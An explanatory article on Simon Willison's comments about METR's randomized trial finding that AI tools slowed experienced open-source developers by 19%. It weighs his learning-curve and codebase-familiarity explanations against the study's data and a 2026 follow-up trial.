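# Simon Willison on METR's study of AI tools and developer productivity

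## METR's trial and Willison's post about it

Simon Willison is an independent open-source programmer who co-created Django, a framework for building websites, and has kept a blog since 2002. He says his blog covers large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), coding agents and AI security. He also wrote LLM, a command-line tool for working with language models. In July 2025 he commented, first on a forum and then on his blog, on a study by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that mostly tests what the newest AI models can do. In this randomized controlled trial, METR chose at random the tasks on which experienced developers could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer on those tasks, but afterwards they believed that the tools had made them faster.

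Willison proposed two explanations for the slowdown. To judge either one, readers need to know something about how METR ran the trial and how reliable the 19% figure is.

### How the trial worked

Most earlier studies had found that AI makes programmers more productive. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) identified two weaknesses in those studies. Some used artificial exercises, such as writing a very basic web server, which probably resemble much of the models' training data. Others tracked real work but counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. METR instead timed real tasks, and had the developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

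The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their repository (the stored code and history of a project) for five years and had made 1,500 recorded changes to it. The repositories included scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell language. On average, they were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour rather than a bonus per finished task, because a bonus might have tempted them to split their work into smaller tasks or lower their standards.

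Each developer began by listing issues, the bug reports, feature requests and other work items that a software project keeps track of. These were things the developer wanted to do anyway, preferably in pieces of two hours or less. Next to each issue the developer wrote two forecasts: how long it would take with AI, and how long without. Only then did METR flip a simulated coin. On an AI-allowed issue the developer could use any AI tool, or none if none seemed useful. On an AI-disallowed issue generative AI was off limits, though search engines stayed available. (METR had used a different randomization scheme for 25 early issues. Leaving them out gives a slowdown of 20%.)

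The developers then worked through their issues in any order they liked. When a change was ready, they submitted it to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it and might ask for corrections. METR analyzed the active working time that the developers recorded themselves, both before and after review. The measured time therefore included the work needed to meet the project's standards, which were high in these repositories. The developers finished 246 issues, 136 AI-allowed and 110 AI-disallowed, which took two hours each on average.

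On the AI-allowed issues, the developers mainly used Cursor, an AI code editor built on VSCode, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor already had an agent mode that could search a repository, edit files, run commands and try to fix its own errors. METR supplied subscriptions and gave everyone basic training in a half-hour call. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, when these models were among the most capable available.

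### Where the 19% comes from

METR wanted the percentage by which allowing AI changes the time an issue takes. The obvious method is to divide the average time of the AI-allowed issues by the average time of the others, and it gives a slowdown of 34%. The published figure is much smaller because METR estimated it with a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. α is a constant, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. F measures difficulty, and the coin flip cannot have influenced it because developers gave their forecasts beforehand. β measures the effect of allowing AI on issues of the same forecast difficulty. Because the equation uses logarithms, the proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 corresponds to a 19% increase.

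The correction matters because the AI-allowed group happened to be assigned slightly harder issues. Developers had forecast that these would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the AI-disallowed issues. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), but it inflates the raw ratio. Becker and colleagues attribute the whole difference between 34% and 19% to this gap. Scaling the raw ratio by 106/116 lowers 34% to about 22%, which suggests that the gap explains most of the difference. The rest presumably comes from using logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very long issues compared with a plain average.

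METR (2026) gives a confidence interval for the slowdown of +2% to +39%, which is wide and has a lower end close to zero. One alternative calculation in the paper, which resamples first the developers and then their issues, gives a somewhat wider interval, and it wouldn't take much widening for the interval to include zero. The sample was also small, at sixteen developers, and the effect varied among them. By METR's estimates, AI slowed down three quarters of them and did not slow the rest.

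Measurement errors look like a less serious worry. Some 27 issues had not gone through review when the study ended, so METR filled in an average review time for them. When it replaced that average with deliberately extreme assumptions, the slowdown was 14% or 23%. Among developers who dropped no issues by accident, it was 21%. On issues with usable screen recordings, it was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own time records. These checks make it hard to attribute the slowdown to poor record-keeping, but they don't show how a different 16 developers would have performed.

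### The perception gap

The other main result concerns what people believed. Take a task that needs 100 minutes without AI, and apply each group's average percentage to it:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers, before the work | 76 |
| Estimate by the developers, after the study | 80 |
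| Measured | 119 |

The experts were 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists. They had a detailed description of the study, and METR offered them money for accuracy. The economists predicted that AI would make the tasks 39% shorter, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. Both groups were further off than the developers, who had the advantage of having done the work, but doing it changed the developers' estimate by only four minutes.

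Although the developers were wrong about the overall direction of the effect, their forecasts correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 for the AI-allowed issues, 0.59 for the others), so they could tell a long job from a short one. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since METR found no slowdown on the issues where they expected the largest savings.

One weakness is that developers made a forecast for each issue, but after the study they gave only a single estimate from memory in an exit survey, which is a crude measure. Still, an error of 39 minutes in a task of this size is a lot to attribute to the survey's wording.

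METR considers the perception gap more robust than the slowdown. In explaining how it chose to present the results, METR (2025) points out that the confidence interval comes close to zero but stays far from anything the developers forecast or remembered. Even at the most favorable end of the interval, the 100-minute task takes 102 minutes, well above 80. METR considered using the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup" in a chart title but decided against it because the slowdown was a real measured effect and should be stated clearly. The slowdown was also awkward for METR because its earlier research had shown AI systems improving rapidly and completing tasks that take people an hour or two.

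### Twenty-one possible causes

Developers could choose not to use AI at any time, so in principle being allowed to use it should not have slowed them down. To explain why the tools did slow them down, and why they kept using them anyway, Becker and colleagues listed 21 possible factors and checked each against surveys, interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between subsets of the data.

| METR's verdict | Factors |
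|---|---|
| Likely to contribute (5) | Over-optimism about AI; developers' high familiarity with their repositories; large and complex repositories; low reliability of AI output; unwritten knowledge about the code that the AI lacks |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; AI-allowed issues growing in scope; the order in which developers did their issues; bias in who signed up; trading speed for ease; weaker first submissions; below-average use of AI tools; waiting for AI output; failure to get the best out of the models |
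| Unlikely to contribute (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or under-use of AI; abandoned issues; a fragile outcome measure; a fragile estimator; outdated models |

Some of the factors would be faults in the experiment, such as a biased choice of participants. Others are features of the setting that make the human unusually good or the AI unusually weak. Over-optimism lets a slowdown persist, since people who overestimate how much a tool helps them have no reason to stop using it. A slowdown could also persist without any misjudgment if developers accept slower work because it is easier. METR found some support for this explanation, since 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study, but the developers disagreed about whether AI made the work less effortful.

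"Likely" is tentative here because the trial was too small for statistically reliable comparisons between subgroups. Becker and colleagues call the analysis speculative and warn against relying on any single part of it.

Becker and colleagues also state what the trial does not show. They do not claim that their developers and repositories represent most software work, so the result leaves open whether AI speeds up most programmers. The trial covers only software, and it offers no prediction about later models. (METR's follow-up trial with newer tools leaned towards a speedup, though METR considers its data unreliable.) Better prompting, heavier use of the same models or much more practice with the tools might have produced a speedup even in this setting. The average also doesn't rule out gains on some of the tasks. The results are compatible with large gains on small greenfield projects,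 meaning new software with little existing code to fit into, and on code that the developer doesn't know.

### Willison's comment and his post

METR released the paper on 10 July 2025, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Willison responded almost immediately on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. His "personal theory" was that getting a real productivity boost from AI tools involves a much steeper learning curve than most people expect, and that METR's developers were still learning when it studied them. Among the factors METR considered, this theory is closest to below-average use of AI tools, one of the ten it classed as unclear.

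Nate Rush, who led the study together with Joel Becker, replied in the same thread. The timing is possible to reconstruct from the feed of Rush's comments, which he posts as narush (2025). Hacker News numbers its items in sequence, and the reply to Willison has a lower number than a comment stamped 18:16 UTC on 10 July, so the exchange had taken place by then. Rush made five points, most of them doubts about the learning-curve theory, and then a general one. With a result this surprising, he wrote, it is easy to find one factor that resonates and conclude that it explains everything. His own guess was that many factors contributed, at least five of them likely and at least nine more that METR couldn't rule out. (The paper now lists ten in that second group.)

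Two days later, on 12 July, Willison (2025) published a short blog post that introduces METR and the trial, then reprints his Hacker News comment, most of Rush's reply and the paper's table of the five likely factors. Willison agrees with Rush that jumping to a single factor is "a shallow and unproductive way to think about this report". He then says he can't resist doing that, and picks a different factor than before. He now points to the developers' deep existing understanding of their repositories, and adds that they were presumably working on non-trivial issues, since someone would have dealt with the trivial ones long ago. This time his choice is on METR's list of likely causes. He doesn't withdraw his "initial intuition", the learning curve, or say how much weight each explanation should carry.

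Willison has no objection to the study itself. He calls it "a really interesting paper", notes that developer productivity is notoriously difficult to measure, and hopes for more research with a similar level of detail, singling out the 143 hours of screen recordings that METR labeled by hand. The reprint omits one substantial part of Rush's reply. Rush had ended by saying that a key lesson for him was that developers were so over-optimistic in their self-reports that they reported a speedup when AI had slowed them down, and that this didn't depend on which tool they used.

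## Whether a long learning curve explains the slowdown

Willison's first theory is that adding AI to an established way of working slows developers down at first, then speeds them up once they have had enough practice. On this theory, METR measured them during the slow period.

### The case for the theory

The study's results are consistent with a long learning curve. More than half of the developers (56%) had never used Cursor. Each developer worked on about 15 issues, roughly half of them with AI allowed, so a newcomer who did an average share would have finished the trial with about 20 hours of practice. AI sped up a quarter of the participants, and one of the best results came from the developer with the most Cursor experience, the only one with more than 50 hours. Willison quoted Becker and colleagues, who thought it plausible, given that developer's speedup, that Cursor has "a high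 skill ceiling".

Willison already held this view on 11 March 2025, while METR's developers were still at work and there was no result to explain. In *Here’s how I use LLMs to help me write code*, he called coding with language models "difficult and unintuitive" (Willison, 2025) and warned that anyone who calls it easy is misleading people, probably without meaning to. The guide describes what there is to learn, little of which a half-hour training call would teach. He thinks most of the skill is managing the context, which is all the text in the current conversation that the model works from. A user has to know what to paste in, and when to abandon a conversation that has gone wrong and start a new one. It also helps to know when a model's training data ends, since the data won't cover later changes to a software library, and to keep notes on the tasks that models can't do.

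Very little of the guide is specific to Cursor, though. Willison mostly worked in the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps, where he found it easier to understand what was going into the context, and he wrote that he hadn't spent enough time with Cursor's agent feature to recommend it or not. The 56% is therefore a less direct measure of inexperience than it looks, because someone new to Cursor could have spent hundreds of hours with chatbots and already had the chance to learn most of what the guide teaches.

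### Rush's reply

Some of Rush's five points hurt the theory much more than others.

He began with earlier research, noting that some of the studies that found a speedup had used developers with no more experience of their tools than METR's developers had, and sometimes less. If inexperience causes a slowdown, it should have caused one in those studies too. This objection seems to me to force a change in the theory, because Willison needs to explain why METR's result differs from the others. He could reply that inexperience barely slows developers on a simple exercise, where almost any prompt works, but slows them a lot in a million-line repository, where they have to know what to show the model. That is plausible, but it would mean that the repositories explain the slowdown as much as inexperience does.

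Rush next pointed out that more than 90% of the developers had reasonable experience of prompting language models, and that most used VSCode, the editor from which Cursor derives. This weakens any claim that they were novices. Rush added that before METR found the slowdown, outside reviewers had worried only about prompting experience, and Cursor was generally thought to be easy for VSCode users. This second argument is less persuasive, because Willison claims that the learning curve is steeper "than most people expect", which is consistent with most people having expected Cursor to be easy.

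The same answer applies to Rush's remark about the expert forecasters. The forecasters predicted a large speedup even though METR had told them how experienced the developers were. They would make this mistake if people generally underestimate the learning curve.

Developers who rely on AI for a long time may also get worse at working without it. Suppose a task takes someone 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, and that after a year of heavy AI use it takes 125 minutes by hand and still 119 with AI. A trial like METR's would then show a speedup of about 5%, although the developer is no better at using AI. This possibility weakens the evidence that people might offer for a learning curve, including the fast developer with more than 50 hours in Cursor, but it doesn't count against the learning curve as a cause of the slowdown.

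Willison's theory depends on these tools involving skills that people pick up only after hundreds of hours. Rush ended by conceding that a long tail of such skills is "totally possible" and that METR's study doesn't really address it.

### Short curves and long ones

METR found no sign that a modest amount of practice helps. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Experience with GitHub Copilot (an AI coding assistant) or with chatbots made no visible difference either. The slowdown stayed about the same when METR excluded up to the first eight AI-allowed issues each developer did. METR also saw no clear trend in the slowdown across developers' first 50 hours in Cursor.

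Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, a blog post from the day after the release, lists these checks as the answer to anyone who suspects a steep learning curve. Whether they answer it depends on what "steep" means. Willison uses the phrase in its everyday sense, that learning is slow and difficult, though on a graph of skill against practice a steep curve means fast learning. If people learned Cursor quickly, METR should have seen the slowdown shrink within a few dozen hours, so the checks are decent evidence against a short learning curve. They are poor evidence against one that takes hundreds of hours, because almost nobody in the trial had practiced for that long.

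If the learning curve is long, it is still a little odd that 50 hours of practice brought no visible progress, since most skills improve fastest at the start. But the trial was too small to detect gradual improvement, and a fall in the slowdown from 25% to 15% could easily have gone unnoticed. The check that drops early issues has especially little data left when it drops the most. Developers averaged only eight or nine AI-allowed issues each, so dropping the first eight leaves only the later work of those who did more than eight.

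Becker and colleagues also judged that the developers used Cursor about as well as the researchers themselves did, which makes gross incompetence unlikely. The comparison is weaker evidence that the developers had a skill that takes hundreds of hours to acquire, since the researchers may have lacked it too.

### The second experienced developer

The strongest evidence for Willison's theory, a speedup for the one developer with more than 50 hours in Cursor, weakened after the paper went online. A second participant told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this developer down. Becker and colleagues explain in footnote 15 that adding the second developer's issues changes the estimate for the over-50-hours group from a speedup of roughly 25% to roughly zero. They left the original chart unchanged to treat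 all developers' reports alike.

The correction removes the only sign in the data that experience helps, though two people, one faster and one slower, can't show that it doesn't. The correction also exposes a weakness in all the comparisons by hours of past use, which depend on what developers remembered.

Willison probably couldn't have known about any of this. The footnote has no date, but the correction came after the paper was published, and Willison posted only two days after publication. Goedecke, who wrote between the paper's publication and Willison's post, also mentions only the one experienced developer. The section that Goedecke cites as C.2.7 is now C.2.8, so Becker and colleagues revised the paper at some later point. Willison's post has no added note about the correction.

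The single-developer result spread further. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, a newsletter article apparently from late July 2025, presented it alongside Willison's theory and called Willison an unbiased expert. The article warned that one developer is a tiny sample. It also said that 44% of the developers had never used Cursor, when in fact 44% had used it.

The Pragmatic Engineer identified the fast developer as Quentin Anthony, a PhD student, and gave the speedup as 38%. METR's 25% is for the over-50-hours group, so the two figures presumably cover different sets of issues. Anthony explains his speedup mainly by how he works, not by how many hours he had used Cursor. He uses language models only on tasks he knows they can handle, such as writing tests or understanding unfamiliar code, and avoids them for low-level systems code. He sets strict time limits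 when trying them on anything new, and tries to stay off social media while waiting for output.

This is a skill, and Willison similarly advises readers in his guide to note what models can't do. It might even be the most important skill, since a developer who always knew when not to use AI would have had little reason to slow down. But people learn that judgment through practice only if they notice when AI has slowed them down. METR's developers believed AI was making them faster, so many more hours of the same experience might not have corrected them.

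### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a similar design. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 24 February 2026. The trial had 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers were among the 16 in the original study. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

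| Group | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the returning developers, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would now take 82 minutes with it. They had months of extra practice, so the apparent change from a slowdown to a speedup would fit Willison's explanation, but both new intervals include zero, and the +19% also covers six people who didn't come back. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, and pointed out that METR considers the data too compromised for a reliable result.

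The main problem is selection. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR (2026) quotes one who avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. This can lower the estimate of how much time AI saves. For example, if three tasks each need 100 minutes without AI, and with AI two of them take 95 minutes and the third takes 20, AI saves 30% of the total time. If the developer keeps the third task out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of 5%.

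The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some worked on something unrelated while a coding agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the estimates because the selection effects mostly hide gains. Partly from talking to participants, it also thinks AI likely helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data on the size of that increase "only very weak evidence". *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates an average speedup of 6%, and 25% for the developer who gained most. So there is no sign of experts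 with enormous gains among the participants, but such experts are also the people most likely to have stayed away.

Even a flawless version of this trial couldn't have tested the learning curve, because METR randomized access to AI, not experience with it. Between the two trials, developers gained practice, but they also got better models and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which spread during 2025. Some may also have lost the habit of working by hand, as Rush had warned. One participant compared going back to the old way with crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) credits the change to more recent models. That is a reasonable guess, but the trial can't separate the effect of newer models from that of practice, so it can't support Willison's explanation either. Comparing the returning developers with the new recruits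 doesn't help, because the two groups worked on different kinds of projects and their intervals overlap almost entirely.

Two later METR projects provide slightly more direct evidence. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in the value of their work. Willison's theory predicts this, but it could also happen because people who get little from a tool tend to stop using it. The gains are also self-reported.

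The other project is a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, which METR published on 30 November 2026. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure speedup over unaided work. It does show that a better model can make a large difference without extra practice, so it is risky to attribute the change between METR's two trials to learning. A comparable test of practice would hold the model fixed and compare newcomers with people who have hundreds of hours of experience, and METR doesn't appear to have run one. Willison doesn't seem to have commented on the follow-up.

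## Whether the developers' knowledge of their own code explains it

Willison's second explanation, the developers' deep understanding of their repositories, doesn't depend on how skilled they were with AI. He gives it one sentence and doesn't explain how knowing the code could make AI a hindrance, though Becker and colleagues offer an explanation.

### How expertise could make AI less useful

Much of AI's help to programmers is in finding things out, such as which file to change or how a library works. Someone who has worked on a repository for five years already knows most of this, so AI saves them less time. Experts also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. One participant said a particular line had to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility" that the model had no information about. Another said that AI behaves like a new contributor and edits the wrong places.

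An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives an idea of how much such knowledge helps. METR timed maintainers and outside contractors on a handful of issues from one of its own repositories. On the four issues it could compare, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. One of the issues, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and AI models failed at it in all of about 30 attempts. The models had good knowledge of the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase, and the contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did. Four issues are too few for a reliable ratio, but they show that models can struggle with a job that is easy for someone who knows the code.

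A made-up example shows how this can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose that trying a task with AI takes 30 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking, and works 40% of the time. When it fails, the developer does the task by hand. A newcomer who needs 150 minutes by hand would take 30 + 0.6 × 150 = 120 minutes on average, saving 30 minutes. An expert who needs 60 minutes by hand would take 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 66 minutes on average, losing 6. The AI succeeds equally often for both, but each success saves the expert less time.

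### The familiarity ratings

METR has some direct evidence. Before the coin flip, developers rated their experience with each type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert). They also rated how much they would need to look up, from 1 (extensive documentation) to 3 (could do it entirely from memory). Becker and colleagues then added a familiarity term to their regression:

log T = α + β₁·AI + β₂·X + β₃·(AI × X) + δ·log F

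X is 1 for a familiar type of task and 0 for an unfamiliar one, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The slowdown is e^β₁ − 1 on unfamiliar tasks and e^(β₁+β₃) − 1 on familiar ones, so Willison's explanation predicts a positive β₃. The results on both scales fit this prediction, since AI slowed developers down more on types of task they knew well and on tasks for which they reported needing few outside resources. Becker and colleagues call this "moderate evidence".

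The evidence that familiarity with the code explains the slowdown seems weak to me. METR collected familiarity ratings only for the later half of the issues, about 120. Splitting those by familiarity and by whether AI was allowed leaves roughly 30 in each group. METR also didn't randomize familiarity, so the familiar tasks may have differed in other ways, such as being more routine.

The paper says that it counted ratings of 1 and 2 on the second scale as low resource needs, but on the form those ratings mean that the developer needed to look things up. This is probably an error in the text. If the analysis did group the issues that way, the result would be evidence against Willison's view.

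More importantly, the ratings describe types of task, while Willison's point is about repositories. A developer can know a repository thoroughly without ever having written a Git hook (a script that runs automatically when someone records a change). Everyone in the trial was working on a project they already contributed to, so METR could not compare them with developers who were new to the code.

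The developers' knowledge of their projects also varied more than the average of 1,500 recorded changes suggests. According to METR's figures, which are rounded to protect anonymity, nine of the 16 developers had made around 300 changes and two had made around 30. One developer had made more than 9,000, which raises the average. Still, twelve of the 16 ranked among the top few contributors to their projects, so "deep understanding" fairly describes most of them.

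### Large, old repositories

Familiarity is also hard to separate from the size and age of the code, which Becker and colleagues list as another likely cause. Their evidence on size comes mostly from developers' comments. One said AI made strange changes in other parts of the code, which took time to find and remove. Another blamed failed edits on the length of a single file.

The average of 1.1 million lines is again misleading, because stdlib, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines, accounts for more than half of the total. The median repository had about 350,000 lines. That is still far more than the exercises in earlier studies, but an explanation based on size alone would need to justify grouping projects of such different sizes together. METR's follow-up included smaller and newer projects and still found only a small effect among its new recruits, although selection makes that result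 hard to interpret.

### Whether the easy issues were gone

Willison's presumption that the remaining issues were non-trivial is the weaker part of his explanation. METR asked developers to break up anything longer than two hours. About half of the issues weren't formally on the projects' own lists, and METR tracked them separately. One developer called the work "the same set of tasks, but sampled from the small end". Developers also dropped 11 issues that proved too hard, which made the finished set a little easier.

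Small tasks can go undone for years in a busy project. Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, describes on the blog domenic.me how this happened at jsdom, a JavaScript reimplementation of much of a web browser. Denicola has run the project since 2012 and is now its only active maintainer. In recent years, Denicola had spent most of the time available for jsdom responding to other people's contributions. The trial was a chance to work through the backlog, which included a bug fix that took six minutes.

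Well-Typed (2025), a Haskell company with two developers in the trial, published the full list of their issues. One was to update a version constraint so that Cabal, a Haskell build tool, would accept a newer library. Others, such as a crash in the compiler's generated code, were clearly not trivial, so Willison is partly right.

His main argument doesn't depend on the presumption. An expert has little time to save on a short task in familiar code, and writing a prompt and checking the answer can easily take longer than a six-minute fix.

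### What the participants describe

The Well-Typed account is useful because it dates from April 2025, three months before METR announced the result. The developer who worked on Cabal found AI very good in areas he didn't know. It suggested the probable cause of a fault in the project's automated checks, which he was "quite clueless about". It also saved him several hours by helping him write a script in a language he hardly knew. Other participants reported similar gains to METR, and one estimated that a first attempt at Git hooks would have taken three more hours without AI.

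In Cabal's own code, AI often produced plausible code with the wrong design, and the temptation to repair it was "the biggest waste of time". But it did well on routine work there, such as simple definitions, test files and a new error message that needed small changes in many places. How much judgment a task requires may therefore matter as much as how well the developer knows the code.

Denicola's experience at jsdom was worse. Cursor's agent wrote tests that left out the link to the bug report, or tested imagined problems instead of the one a user had reported. A batch of tests that Denicola forecast would take an hour took 4 hours 20 minutes, though Denicola warns against reading much into single tasks, since forecasts were wrong in both directions with and without AI. The models were also bad at implementing web standards. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept trying to add a constant that isn't in the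 current standard, because older parts of the standard had similar constants.

Denicola doubts that inexperience with AI explains much of the slowdown and points to large codebases, expert developers and unreliable AI, which is close to Willison's second view. Yet few of these failures involved unwritten knowledge. The neighboring directories were full of correctly written tests and the web standards are public, so the models had or could have had the relevant information but failed to use it.

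A small METR experiment provides similar evidence. In *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two of the trial's repositories without human help. METR checked the issues by hand and believed none required private knowledge. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 attempts METR reviewed was ready to merge. Nearly all lacked adequate tests, and most had poor documentation or formatting errors. METR (2026) later asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to other projects, and they would not have accepted many of those that passed the automated tests.

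METR estimated that repairing the attempts that passed would take 26 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue. Such a large saving would be hard to reconcile with a slowdown, but METR calls the estimates very rough. The reviewers also had a finished human solution to compare against, whereas a developer in the trial first had to find out what was wrong.

Experts can also write down some of what they know for the model. Cursor lets users store instructions about a project's conventions. Denicola wrote none because he judged that it wouldn't be worth the effort for nine AI-allowed issues. Another participant had put off writing them and kept correcting the same small style violations. Willison's two explanations overlap here, because knowing what to tell the model is one of the skills that developers might learn with practice.

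That second participant also kept some tasks out of the trial. Some felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, and large, open-ended work on new software was hard to write up as an issue. If familiarity matters as much as Willison thinks, AI should have helped most with new software, so leaving that work out would have made AI look less useful than it was across all the developer's work.

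### Why familiarity alone doesn't produce a loss

AI use was optional, so an expert who knew the tool didn't help could have ignored it. In the made-up example, the expert loses six minutes only because they try AI. Developers' familiarity with their code can therefore explain why AI didn't help, but for AI to slow them down by 19%, they also had to keep using it when it made them slower.

In the 44 usable, labeled recordings of AI-allowed work, developers went without AI only 16.4% of the time. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on a problem with AI before discarding the changes and solving it by hand. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took another 4%. On a task that takes 119 minutes instead of 100, that is about 15 minutes, not counting time spent on prompts. Since the developers also wrote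 less code themselves, the added work must have taken more than 19 minutes to outweigh the time they saved.

The obvious reason the developers kept using AI is that they wrongly thought it was saving them time. The experiment may also have encouraged them to use it. METR's written instructions left the choice of tools open, but Well-Typed says that its developers "were encouraged to use the AI as much as possible". Some participants told METR that being in a study had led them to overuse AI. Becker and colleagues found no clear difference in slowdown between developers who reported normal use and those who reported experimenting or using AI as much as possible, although they write in a caption that the second group slowed down more. Even if overuse was part of the problem, familiarity with the code would still matter, because wasting half an hour adds proportionally more time to a task that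 a developer would otherwise finish quickly.

Other studies also suggest that knowing the code removes most of the benefit. However, the paper lists three field studies of experienced developers who knew their codebases well, and all three found increases in output, of 26% to 55%. Rush's first objection to the learning-curve explanation therefore applies to familiarity with the code too. The results may differ partly because those studies measured output, which AI can inflate. The averages may also hide smaller gains among experts. The largest of the three was a trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), its 26% gain came mainly from junior developers, while senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports,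 found that the literature treats developer experience and task complexity inconsistently, so such comparisons are shaky.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, found that after GitHub Copilot arrived, core developers of open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. The match with METR's 19% slowdown is a coincidence. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to extra work on code from less experienced contributors, whereas METR timed developers on their own issues.

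At least one developer in METR's trial had both expertise and a large gain in speed. Quentin Anthony, whose speedup was 38%, told DX, a company that studies developer productivity, that he had worked on GPT-NeoX, a library for training language models. According to METR's rounded figures, its GPT-NeoX participant was among that project's top few contributors, though with only some tens of recorded changes. In The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), Anthony says that developers call language models tools "but treat them more like a magic bullet". He uses them only where he expects them to work, and the expert in the example would need the same habit.

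## What the trial implies for Willison's estimates of his own speed

Willison has given figures for his own gains from AI at least twice, once before METR's trial and once after. Both figures cover only the time he spends typing code, so his overall gain is smaller than they suggest at first glance.

On 15 September 2024, Willison wrote in *Speed matters* (2024) that prompting a language model gave him a 5-10x boost in the time he spent typing code, which was only about 10% of what he did to build software. He gave a lower figure on 6 August 2025, less than a month after his post about METR, in *No, AI is not Making Engineers 10x as Productive* (2025), a short post about Colton Voege's essay of the same title. There he put his gain at 2-5x on the parts of his job that involve typing code, which he again called a small portion of the whole. He had never found claims of a tenfold gain convincing.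 The trial may not have influenced the lower figure, since his wording, "I've estimated", suggests he had settled on it earlier.

### What the estimates add up to

Speeding up a small part of a job saves little time overall. If typing takes a share p of the total time and AI makes it s times as fast, the saving is p × (1 − 1/s) of the total. The August 2025 post gives no percentage for typing, so the second row below uses the 10% from 2024.

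| Estimate | Speed on typing | Saving in total time | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 5-10x | 8-9% | 1.09-1.10x |
| August 2025 | 2-5x | 5-8% | 1.05-1.09x |

Even if typing took no time at all, Willison would save only 10%.

That is hard to reconcile with Willison's suspicion, also in the August post, that engineers who really know how to use the tools would gain more than 20% in productivity. He presumably counts himself among them. Voege thought AI might make certain tasks 20-50% faster, but that bottlenecks elsewhere would keep productivity from rising by 20%. A 20% rise in productivity means doing the same work in 17% less time. To save that much by typing alone, Willison would have to spend about 21% of his time typing if AI made it five times as fast, or a third if AI made it only twice as fast.

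The rest could come from other parts of the job. In 2024 Willison was already using language models to explore software libraries, build experimental prototypes and write tests, but he gave no figure for the time this saved him.

Taken literally, a saving of 5-8% isn't far from METR's result. It falls outside the confidence interval, whose favorable end is 2% more time, but is much closer than the 20% saving the developers believed they had made. The comparison is loose because METR timed work on specific issues, where typing probably takes up more than 10% of the time.

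### Fast typing and slow tasks

Someone can type code several times as fast with AI and still take longer to finish, if AI adds more time elsewhere than it saves on typing. METR's screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. Becker and colleagues hand-labeled 128 recordings, totaling 143 hours, or 29% of all the time the developers worked. The labels recorded what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. The researchers then dropped recordings that showed cheating, had broken video for more than a tenth of their length, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. That left 74 recordings, totaling 84 hours.

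When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent time prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it, and they were idle for a somewhat larger share.

The following example is invented, except that the waiting and reviewing times match METR's averages of 4% and 9%. A developer has a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, and AI makes the typing three times as fast:

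| Activity | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
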